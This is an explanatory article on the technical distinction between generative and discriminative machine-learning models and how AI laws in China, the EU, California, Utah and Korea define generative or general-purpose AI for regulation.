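# Generative versus discriminative AI as a basis for regulating risk

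## The two kinds of model, and what it means to regulate by kind

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written instructions. Statisticians sort the resulting models into two kinds. A discriminative model learns to tell categories apart, for example by estimating the probability that an email is spam. A generative model learns what the data themselves look like, so it can also produce new examples. In common speech, and increasingly in legislation, "generative AI" has come to refer more loosely to software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio, video or code.

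Several jurisdictions now place duties on generative AI that they do not place on other AI. Systems that rank posts, score loan applicants or flag suspects fall under different rules, or under none. Whether this division matches the risks is a policy question, but its terms come from a technical distinction that predates the laws and is much less clear-cut than they make it appear.

### Two ways to filter spam

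Write x for an input, such as an email, and y for a label, such as "spam". A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input. A generative model learns p(x,y), the probability of that input and that label occurring together, or simply p(x) where there are no labels. A generative model can still classify. It does so through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

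The standard teaching example is naive Bayes, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) applies to spam, among other things. The model stores how common each class is and how often each word appears in each class. If an office receives 1,000 emails and 30% are spam, there are 300 spam emails and 700 others. If the word "prize" appears in 40% of the spam and 2% of the other mail, then 120 spam emails and 14 others contain it. An email containing "prize" is therefore spam with probability 120/134, or about 90%. A real filter does this with thousands of words at once, multiplying their probabilities as if words occurred independently within each class. The method is called "naive" because they don't.

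The same probabilities can also be used to generate an email. The procedure first picks a class, choosing spam with probability 0.3. If it picks spam, it includes "prize" with probability 0.4 and every other word in the vocabulary with its own probability. The result is the contents of an artificial email in no particular order, since the model holds no information about word order. Nobody would mistake it for a real email, but producing it is generation in the exact statistical sense, even though the program's only job is to sort mail.

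Logistic regression, the usual discriminative counterpart, skips the description of the mail and fits the answer directly. With one word to go on, it learns a starting score θ and a weight β for "prize", and turns them into a probability:

p(spam|x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + βx))

Here x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. For this office's mail, the fitted values are about θ = −1.34 and β = 3.49, which give 90% for an email with the word and 21% for one without it, as Bayes' rule does. But these two values don't determine how common "prize" is or how much of the mail is spam. An office where half of all emails mention a prize could have the same values, so the fitted model does not provide a distribution from which to sample emails.

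Around 2000, most researchers thought discriminative models made better classifiers, because they believed one should not solve a harder general problem on the way to an easier specific one. In the classic comparison, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) tested that belief on naive Bayes, a generative model, and logistic regression, a discriminative one. They proved that with enough training data logistic regression does at least as well, and usually better, but that naive Bayes can reach its own final error rate with far fewer examples. Under conditions they specify, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of input features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. The generative model therefore does better when data are scarce, and the discriminative model overtakes it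 when data are plentiful.

Later work suggests the result holds less generally. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, challenged the two regimes with experiments and simulations. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) objects that the original analysis assumes logistic regression minimises its number of errors directly, which is impractical. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, ran 2,835 experiments on text classification with transformers, the network design behind current language models. In their smallest networks, the two regimes disappeared, and the discriminative approach did better once there was enough data to learn anything. In their largest, generative models did better when there were few labelled examples.

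This literature compares models that do the same job, which matters to a regulator because their errors can cause the same harm. Both of the office's models are spam filters that take in the same email and return the same kind of label, and either can lose an invoice by mislabeling it. Whether a model is generative or discriminative describes how it reaches an answer, which makes no difference to an applicant whose job offer has gone to the junk folder.

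### Where the boundary gives way

A language model is generative in the statistical sense, because it assigns a probability to whole texts. It gets there by classifying. The probability of a text breaks up into a chain:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each link has the form p(y|x), where the input x is the text so far and the label y is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin note in passing that predicting the next word amounts to classifying the context, with one class for each possible word. To write an email, the program picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and classifies again, repeating this a few hundred times.

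Language models also work as ordinary classifiers. For example, anyone can paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether it is spam. Kasa and colleagues used a more formal method. They put each candidate label in front of a text in turn, had the model compute the text's probability given that label, and chose the label that made the text most probable. This is the office's spam calculation with a neural network instead of word counts.

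And a classifier can turn out to be a generative model. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the raw score f(x)[y] that an image classifier computes for each possible label. To get p(y|x), the classifier exponentiates each score and divides by the sum over the labels. Divide instead by a single constant Z, which covers all images and all labels, and the same scores define a joint distribution:

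p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Nothing in the network has changed, and dividing this by p(x) gives back the original classifier exactly.

Rereading a classifier's scores this way requires no change to the network, but it is not very useful on its own. Adding the same amount to every score for a given image changes p(x) but not the classification, so ordinary classifier training does not push p(x) towards the real distribution of images. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the network on p(x) as well, and a single set of weights then did both jobs tolerably well. It labelled 92.9% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, against 95.8% for a pure classifier. It also generated new images, which scored about level with those of a dedicated image generator on one measure of quality and clearly worse on another. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative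 classifier* (2020) makes a similar point with simpler models. It shows that logistic regression is a special case of naive Bayes used discriminatively, and concludes that the usual definitions do not divide models into separate families.

BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, is hard to classify in practice. They trained it by hiding some of the words in a text, typically 15%, and having it predict them from the words on either side. This training is self-supervised, because the hidden words are the correct answers and no person has to label anything. Engineers then used BERT mostly for classification and search. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, define generative AI chiefly by self-supervised training. They concede in a footnote that BERT is trained this way but is not generative in the sense of writing fluent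 new text.

Even the claim that BERT does not generate text is now less certain. Alex Wang (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, sampled sentences from BERT and found them fluent, though slightly worse than those of a conventional left-to-right model. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) nonetheless calls models of this type unsuitable for open-ended writing without significant changes to their architecture. Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026), in *dLLM*, turned ModernBERT, a later model of the same design, into a chatbot without such changes, by training it further on examples of instructions and replies. The larger version of their chatbot beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, on most of their benchmarks.

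Amador Díaz López (2026), in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, tested the limits of the original BERT. Without further training, the model restored 61.0% of hidden words when 15% of the text was masked, but only 24.4% when 60% was masked, and it could not generate text from a fully masked input. On school science questions, 71.4% of its outputs matched none of the answer options. Light further training of a small part of the network cut that share to 12.8%. According to *How To Build a Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), varying the proportion of masked words during training turns BERT into a generative model that one can properly sample from.

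All of these models are weak by 2026 standards. After full retraining, the original BERT scored 24.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%. But quality matters less for a legal category than the fact that someone who downloads a model can cheaply adapt it from one kind to the other. A label that was accurate on the day of release may be wrong a month later.

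### Three meanings of "generative"

Much of the confusion in policy debate comes from conflating three meanings of "generative." In the statistical sense, a generative model learns how the data are distributed, p(x) or p(x,y). In the training sense, which Wang and Barocas prefer, it is a model that developers build by self-supervision, usually at large scale, with no particular task in mind. In the output sense, generative AI is any system that produces content. A chatbot is generative in all three senses, which is probably why people rarely notice the difference, but other systems are generative in some senses and not others.

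| System | Statistical sense | Training sense | Output sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter using naive Bayes | Yes | No | No |
| Spam filter using logistic regression | No | No | No |
| Translation program trained only on pairs of sentences | No | No | Yes |
| BERT as released | Roughly | Yes | Barely |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The translation program learns p(y|x), where x is a French sentence and y its English version. It has one task, and it was trained on correct answers supplied by human translators. Statistically it is discriminative, like logistic regression, even though it generates text. BERT is only roughly generative because filling in hidden words approximates the joint distribution without modelling it outright. Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative".

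Laws usually take the output sense. Wang and Barocas point to legislative proposals that add "content" to the list of things an AI system might produce. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), connects the change to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, after which drafters reworked capability-based definitions to make sure they covered the new systems. Definitions built around automated decisions needed no reworking because they had never depended on a technique. The wording varies by statute, and the EU's AI Act adds a category of general-purpose models, which it defines by a different property, the breadth of tasks a model can perform.

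One sensible reason to prefer the output sense is that anyone can see that a program has made a picture without access to its training code. But a model's output also depends on how it is used. A recruiter who has a chatbot answer "reject" or "interview" for each applicant is using it as a classifier. A drafter who looked only at those one-word answers might not count the underlying model as generative, but Wang and Barocas would, even if someone had fine-tuned it (trained it further) for that one purpose.

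### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The spam example depends on the difference between a model and a system, which matters throughout AI law. A model is the trained mathematical object, made up of the network's design and the numbers, or weights, set by training. A system is what people use, which is the model plus its interface, instructions, filters, databases and thresholds. The model produces the figure of 90%, but someone still has to decide what happens to an email with that score. Two offices with identical models can therefore lose very different amounts of mail. An office that deletes everything above 80% would delete this email, while one that deletes only above 95% would deliver it.

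The provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, is often a different firm from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. (American statutes tend to say "developer" for the provider.) Adams and colleagues warn that companion terms like these can affect a law's reach as much as its definition of AI does. When a system is task-specific, meaning built for a single defined job such as screening CVs, both the provider and the employer who buys it know what it is for. That shared knowledge disappears with a large language model, because the provider sells a general tool, one company fine-tunes it, another builds it into a product, and a fourth party uses the product on people.

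Wang and Barocas stress how this affects liability, which generally depends on whether a party could have foreseen the harm. Courts do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. The AI Act deals with part of the problem by treating a deployer as a provider if the deployer substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Liability is harder to assign when fine-tuning has altered the model so thoroughly that no one can separate the original maker's contribution from the adapter's. A duty that attaches to a kind of model falls first on the original maker, who controls the most and may know least about the eventual use.

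Lawmakers who want to single out some models at the top of the chain often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in training. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can calculate this figure before training begins and an inspector can check it, but it doesn't show what anyone will do with the model.

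### Rules that aim at one thing and measure another

Training compute is a proxy, an easily checked property that a rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Speed limits also rely on a proxy, because legislators want to prevent dangerous driving but a camera can measure speed. A rule built on a proxy is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Wang and Barocas note that a compute threshold could cover climate models, which are harmless but need a great deal of computation, and miss misinformation bots, which need very little. They add that rules in general have this problem. A standard such as "take reasonable care" avoids most of it, but people then have to guess how a court will apply the standard.

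"Generative" can also serve as a proxy for risk. In an invented example, a market has 100 AI systems, 20 of which would do serious harm if left unsupervised, and a law applies to the 40 that produce content.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative (the law applies) | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not generative (the law does not apply) | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The law covers 28 harmless systems and misses 8 harmful ones. It works like a spam filter that checks for a single word. A system has a 20% chance of being harmful before we know its kind. That chance rises to 30% (12 in 40) if the system is generative and falls to about 13% (8 in 60) if it is not. The category therefore carries some information about harm, but far less than "prize" carried about spam. An inspector who relied on it would spend 70% of the available time on harmless systems and leave two-fifths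 of the harmful ones unexamined.

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Regulators can apply it easily and act before harm occurs, and firms can know in advance whether they are covered. A rule that tracked harm perfectly but required a year of litigation per system might protect fewer people. However, firms can also change their products to avoid a proxy, which the table doesn't account for. Wang and Barocas give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA techniques. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with comparable traits, and possibly comparable or greater risks, outside the rules. Regulators should expect more avoidance when firms can easily move a product out of a regulated category without changing what it does, as they can with generative and discriminative models.

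How serious the errors are also depends on which harm the law targets and how demanding a duty it imposes. If the harm is fake video of real people, almost every harmful system produces content, so the number the law misses, 8 in the table, falls towards zero. If the harm is the wrongful refusal of credit, most of the harmful systems are scoring tools, which the law misses. For the makers of the 28 harmless systems the law covers, a duty to label output would be a small burden, but a duty to pass an outside audit before release could keep some of those systems off the market.

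## Laws that define their subject by the content it generates

Legislators who define "generative" by output have to name the outputs, and they usually add a further condition before any duty applies, such as a public audience, a minimum number of users or a certain kind of conversation. These conditions narrow the law's scope considerably, because a great deal of ordinary software now produces text, images, audio or video. In China, four sets of such rules took effect between January 2023 and July 2026.

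### China

The central text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), dates from July 2023 and took effect that August. The English translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that "have the ability to generate content such as texts, images, audio, or video". The definition sets no requirements for size, training method or range of tasks, so it covers both a program that writes birthday rhymes and a frontier chatbot.

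The Measures apply only to those who use generative AI to offer content-generating services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank whose staff draft refusal letters with a language model is therefore outside the rules, but it would be covered if it offered the same model to the public through a website.

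Providers within scope bear the responsibilities of online content producers. They must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their output free of obscenity, false information and incitement to subversion, separatism or terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the fault, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Training data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property and personal information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination when they choose data and design models. This duty applies only if the product generates content, although discrimination is usually associated with scoring systems.

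Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. The wording suggests that the drafters worried most about false or politically unwelcome content reaching a mass audience, a danger recommenders also pose. The filing procedure comes from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), those rules list generation and synthesis as one of five types of algorithm, alongside ranking, filtering and others. Chinese law therefore puts generators and recommenders in the same broad category for filing purposes.

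China's rules on "deep synthesis", its official term for deepfakes and related techniques, took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) covers the use of generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples also include editing, such as face swapping, voice conversion and even image enhancement and restoration. Providers must verify users' real identities, review inputs and outputs, and publish corrections when someone uses the service to spread false information. If a tool alters a person's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to obtain that person's consent.

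All deep synthesis output must carry a technical mark. Services that could confuse or mislead the public, such as voice cloning or simulated conversation, must add a conspicuous label. These rules address deception about who is speaking or whether an event took place. They do not cover a genuine photograph with a false caption, although it can deceive as many people as a synthetic one.

Further rules on how the labels work took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) covers text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information generated or synthesised with AI. It distinguishes explicit labels, which people can notice, from implicit labels in the file's data, which record the provider's name or code and a reference number. A mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect on the same day, according to Inside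 Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Providers may supply a file without an explicit label if the user asks them to, but they must first set out the user's responsibilities and then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Platforms must check what users upload. If the file's data contain an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If there is no such label but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the notice says that it may be. If neither is present but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, it must mark the content as suspected synthetic. This last step requires a classifier, which can flag a real photograph or miss a fake one. Enforcing a rule about generators therefore depends partly on a discriminative task. An algorithmic feed made up entirely of human-made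 posts needs no label under these Measures, even if the selection strongly shapes what people believe.

### From content to companionship

The newest Chinese rules apply much more narrowly. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. As Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, they cover public services that simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The main targets are AI companions and virtual partners. The rules expressly exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve ongoing emotional interaction.

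An earlier draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) released for comment in December 2025, applied to emotional interaction in general. Its scope clause did not require the interaction to be ongoing and did not list the excluded services. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) took the draft to cover personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions.

In June 2023, Chinese authorities included the online customer service algorithm of Meituan, a delivery company, in a list of 41 registered deep synthesis providers, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023). Generating text was enough to put a bot of that type on the list, but the 2026 rules cover it only if it also keeps up an emotional relationship with the customer.

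The duties are meant to address emotional dependence and its consequences. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and intervene when a user shows signs of planning suicide, including by contacting a guardian or emergency contact. A service needs a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines are small for large technology firms, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, but the authorities can also order a service to stop. Earlier rules still apply, so a companion app must also label its content and file its algorithm.

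This trigger fits its harm more closely than "generates content" would, but it is also harder to apply. It is easy to tell whether a program has produced a sentence, while "ongoing emotional interaction" depends partly on the user. Someone who talks to a work assistant about a divorce every evening may turn it into a companion even if the provider changes nothing. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the rules' central concepts need better definition and recommend a general definition supported by a list of examples. A list would help with familiar products, but it would help less with the work assistant, whose status depends on how a particular person uses it.

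### The European Union: marking and two bans

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has about seventy definitions, including one of "deep fake" but none of "generative AI". The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply based on the range of tasks a model can perform. Article 50(2), however, defines its subject by output. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect its artificial origin. The aim is to prevent deception and protect trust in what people see and read.

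The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending regulation that gave them this extra time also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 50(2) exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, so it probably exempts a program that sharpens a blurred holiday photograph. In China the same program is a deep synthesis service, because the rules list image enhancement, and the sharpened photograph needs at least a technical mark. Both legislatures wanted to catch convincing fakes, and both had to decide how much a machine must change before the result counts as its product, because the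 word "generate" does not settle that question.

A separate duty in Article 50 covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that chatbot and companion providers had to start disclosing on 2 August 2026 that their products are not human. Because interaction triggers this duty, rather than generated content, it would apply to a voice assistant that only played recorded answers, provided the assistant was an AI system and this was not obvious.

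Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned two kinds of generation (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026; Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). One ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) describe the first kind of material as sexual violence, mainly against women, and single out "nudification" apps, which produce a nude image from a picture of a clothed person.

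The legislators prohibited selling or supplying a system in two situations. In the first, generating such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, it is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals list cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, content filters and ways of reporting misuse as examples of safeguards. A ban on the mere ability to generate the material would have removed most image generators from the market, because they could produce it if their makers did nothing to stop them. A deployer commits the offence by using a system in order to make the material. Accidental generation and lawful use of a poorly protected system do not count.

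The first ban does not apply to clothes try-on apps that leave intimate parts covered, or to cartoonish depictions. The recitals in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) add that changing the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulation, but exposing more of the body does. For child abuse material, there is an exception where national law provides a defence, which covers police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

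These two bans are the strongest case so far for defining a rule by output, because the output is itself all or most of the injury. But "generates" is only a small part of the definition. The rest specifies the subject of the picture and the lack of consent and safeguards, and a lawyer advising a provider will spend nearly all their time on those. A site whose algorithm finds and promotes real leaked pictures falls outside the first ban because it neither generates nor manipulates them. Other laws may apply to the site, but it could harm the person in the pictures just as badly.

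### California and Utah

American states have used similar wording for quite different purposes. California's AB 2013 and SB 942, both passed in 2024, use nearly the same definition. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, also passed in 2024, uses a different one, which the legislature narrowed in 2025.

| Statute | What the system does | Further condition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Can generate synthetic content that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data | Available to Californians, and released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 | Publish a summary of the training data |
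| California SB 942 | The same | Over one million monthly visitors or users | Provide a free detection tool, offer visible labels and embed hidden ones |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Simulates human conversation and gives unscripted, human-like responses with little or no human oversight | Used in dealings with consumers | Disclose that it is AI when clearly asked, and unasked in certain high-risk dealings by licensed professions |

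California's wording comes closer to the statistical sense of "generative" than any of the Chinese or European texts. It refers to systems that emulate the structure and characteristics of their training data, which roughly means learning p(x) and sampling from it. But the statutes still require that the system be able to produce content, and they don't require anyone to inspect how it does so. A translation program trained only on pairs of sentences would therefore probably count as generative under these statutes, because its English output resembles the English in its training data, even though the program is statistically discriminative.

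AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative models to disclose, among other things, the sources of their training data, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and when the data were collected. It chiefly serves authors, artists and others whose work or data a developer may have used. The law would not require this disclosure for a credit-scoring model trained on the same personal data, because that model generates no content. If the harm is the undisclosed use of people's data, the definition is under-inclusive. One defense of the distinction is that generative models use far more copyrighted work and can imitate it, but this addresses only the artists' complaint, not the privacy concern.

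SB 942 targets deception, as Article 50(2) does. AB 853 later moved SB 942's start from January to 2 August 2026. SB 942's definition of a generative system includes text, but its labelling and detection duties cover only images, video and audio, so they don't apply to text-only chatbots. The threshold of one million users also excludes small image generators, presumably including some that people choose for making fakes. The legislature accepted narrower coverage in exchange for a rule that falls on firms able to build a detection tool.

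Utah's law is meant to prevent consumers from mistakenly believing that a human is replying. Its definition therefore covers only systems that converse, which excludes image generators with no conversational interface and telephone menus that follow a script. Under the 2025 amendments, the duty to disclose without being asked now applies only to high-risk interactions, such as those in which a system collects health or financial information and gives personal advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. The legislature also moved the Act's expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027.

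A developer has to check its system against each of the three statutes, because the label "generative AI" does not by itself determine which ones apply. A popular picture generator is covered by both Californian laws but may fall outside Utah's, while a law firm's text chatbot can be covered by Utah's law but not by SB 942.

### Korea: one law, three triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates systems based on whether they generate content, where people use them, or how much computation went into training them. Other jurisdictions place these tests in separate laws.

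| Trigger | Test | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data | Tell users in advance and label the output | A picture app |
| High-impact | May significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed field, such as health care, hiring, lending or energy | Tell users in advance, manage risk, explain results and provide human oversight | A loan-scoring model |
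| Large training compute | At least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a figure set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, and report to the ministry | A frontier language model |

A system that meets more than one of these tests takes on the duties of each. A hospital assistant that drafts diagnoses and is built on a frontier model could meet all three, which would require a label for the text, human oversight of the medical decision and a risk assessment of the underlying system. The 70-billion-parameter language model from the earlier compute estimate would need roughly sixteen times as much computation to reach the third threshold, but its output would still need a label.

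This design has an advantage over a single category because each trigger can bring in systems that the others miss. The loan-scoring model generates no content and needs little computation, but a lender can use it to refuse someone a mortgage. The labelling duty can also stay light because it does not have to cover hiring or lending. A video platform's recommender can still escape every trigger, since it need not generate anything, is not in one of the listed fields and may take a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

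Even this law has no test for how broad a system's abilities are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies four relevant definitions in Korean instruments. Together they refer to scale, training on large amounts of unlabelled data, advanced performance and high impact, but none refers to the ability to perform a variety of tasks. The maximum fine is a modest 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing penalties. There is little evidence yet of how the three sets of duties work together in practice.

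### How common the output definition is

The statutes of a few active jurisdictions may not be typical of the rest of the world. Schwab and colleagues offer the widest comparison so far, covering the EU and nineteen states, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They call these "AI middle-powers", meaning jurisdictions that have some influence on the market or on rule-making but no frontier AI developer. They left out the United States and China, which do have frontier developers.

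Five researchers collected laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026, working from the official texts and using AI models to help extract much of the material. They counted a definition only if the instrument's subject was general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, rather than AI in general. They coded each definition by how it brings a system into scope: a written description, a numerical threshold, the context of use, designation by an authority or the kind of content produced. They also recorded which of six features it mentions: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high impact through reach and risk.

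Of the 101 instruments in the study, 42 define generative AI. They contain 52 definitions and come from 17 of the 20 jurisdictions. Just over two thirds of the definitions leave out the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and tend to list types of content instead. Eighteen define generative AI purely by what it produces and include none of the six features. The only definitions in Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan are of this kind. That leaves about 17 that omit variety of tasks but include another feature, most often the training data, which is the most common feature overall and appears in 22 definitions.

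Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions define which systems they cover by a written description, by the kind of content the systems generate, or by both. Only the EU and Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate particular models. Elsewhere, a provider has to decide whether the definition fits its product, and it is often unclear what the definition describes. About half of the definitions refer to a model, but eight use the word "system" while listing properties of a model, and another eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". The choice of term determines whether a duty falls on the original developer or on the firm that builds a product with the model.

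Most of these definitions have little legal force. Only five binding instruments define the class: the AI Act, Korea's Act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI by courts. The other fifteen impose duties without defining it, while nearly half of the guidance, strategies and proposals contain a definition. The popularity of the output definition is weak evidence that it works, because in most of these places nobody has yet had to argue over it in an enforcement case.

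The counts have other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from them. The sample excludes the United States and China, and therefore the Californian statutes and the Chinese rules, so a worldwide count might well show a larger share of definitions by output. The six features come partly from the AI Act, so it is unsurprising that only the EU's definitions mention all of them. Schwab and colleagues also read the Korean texts in translation, with AI assistance and expert checks.

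The study's inclusion rule matters most for the question of where to draw the line, because it admits definitions of generative AI that mention no sign of generality. Some of the tilt towards outputs could therefore come from the selection. Schwab and colleagues tested this by removing the twelve instruments that qualified only through such a definition, which account for 12% of the provisions they recorded. Their main findings on where duties fell held up. But the test does not show how often legislators consider defining AI by its outputs and reject the idea, since a law that regulates hiring software by its use, without defining general-purpose or generative AI, would normally contain no definition to count.

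## General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

Unlike Article 50(2), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on the range of tasks a model can perform. Legislators adopted this test after trying one based partly on whether a model generates content. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, has since returned to using a model's output as a quick way to tell whether it qualifies.

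### From foundation models to Article 3(63)

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. A large language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no particular use until someone gives it one. The problem became pressing with ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

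By April 2023, members of the European Parliament had a draft that dealt directly with general-purpose AI models. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) defined a "foundational model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above a "very high threshold". The draft therefore included both ideas behind the final rules, breadth and computation, before Parliament voted.

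Parliament adopted its position that June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text kept the three features and imposed two layers of duties. Under the first, providers of any foundation model had to show, through design and testing among other things, that they had dealt with foreseeable risks, whether they sold the model alone or inside a product. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher predicted that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately under these rules.

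The second layer was for generative AI, which Holistic AI's *Generative AI* (2023) quotes the text as defining as systems "specifically intended to generate" content such as complex text, images, audio or video. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote, lists the extra duties, which were to disclose that AI made the content, guard against illegal content, and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted training data. Because generative AI was a special case within a broader class, a foundation model used only for sorting documents would have had the first set of duties but not the second.

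The final Act has no special case for generative models. Its drafters moved the duty to mark AI-generated content to Article 50(2) and extended the duty to summarize training data to all general-purpose models, whatever they produce. The duty to guard against illegal content has no direct counterpart among the duties that all these models share.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example, and does not specify any type of output, such as text or images.

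The Act mentions generative models in its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede an EU law's articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 99 calls large generative models a "typical example" of a general-purpose model because they can generate content flexibly, which suits them to many tasks. They are only an example, and recital 97 describes the whole category by its models' generality and the range of tasks they can perform competently. *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's telecommunications and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise contrasts these models with specialised ones, such as a model that finds faulty components on a production line.

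The verb "generate" would not distinguish generative from discriminative AI under the Act. Article 3(1), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces, defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". By that wording, a spam filter generates an output each time it classifies an email.

### How output came back

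"Significant generality" is hard to measure, and a company has to know whether the law applies before it can comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that nobody could write a precise list of the tasks a model must perform. They offer an "indicative criterion" that a company can check more easily. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

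- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider's lawyers will consult them first.

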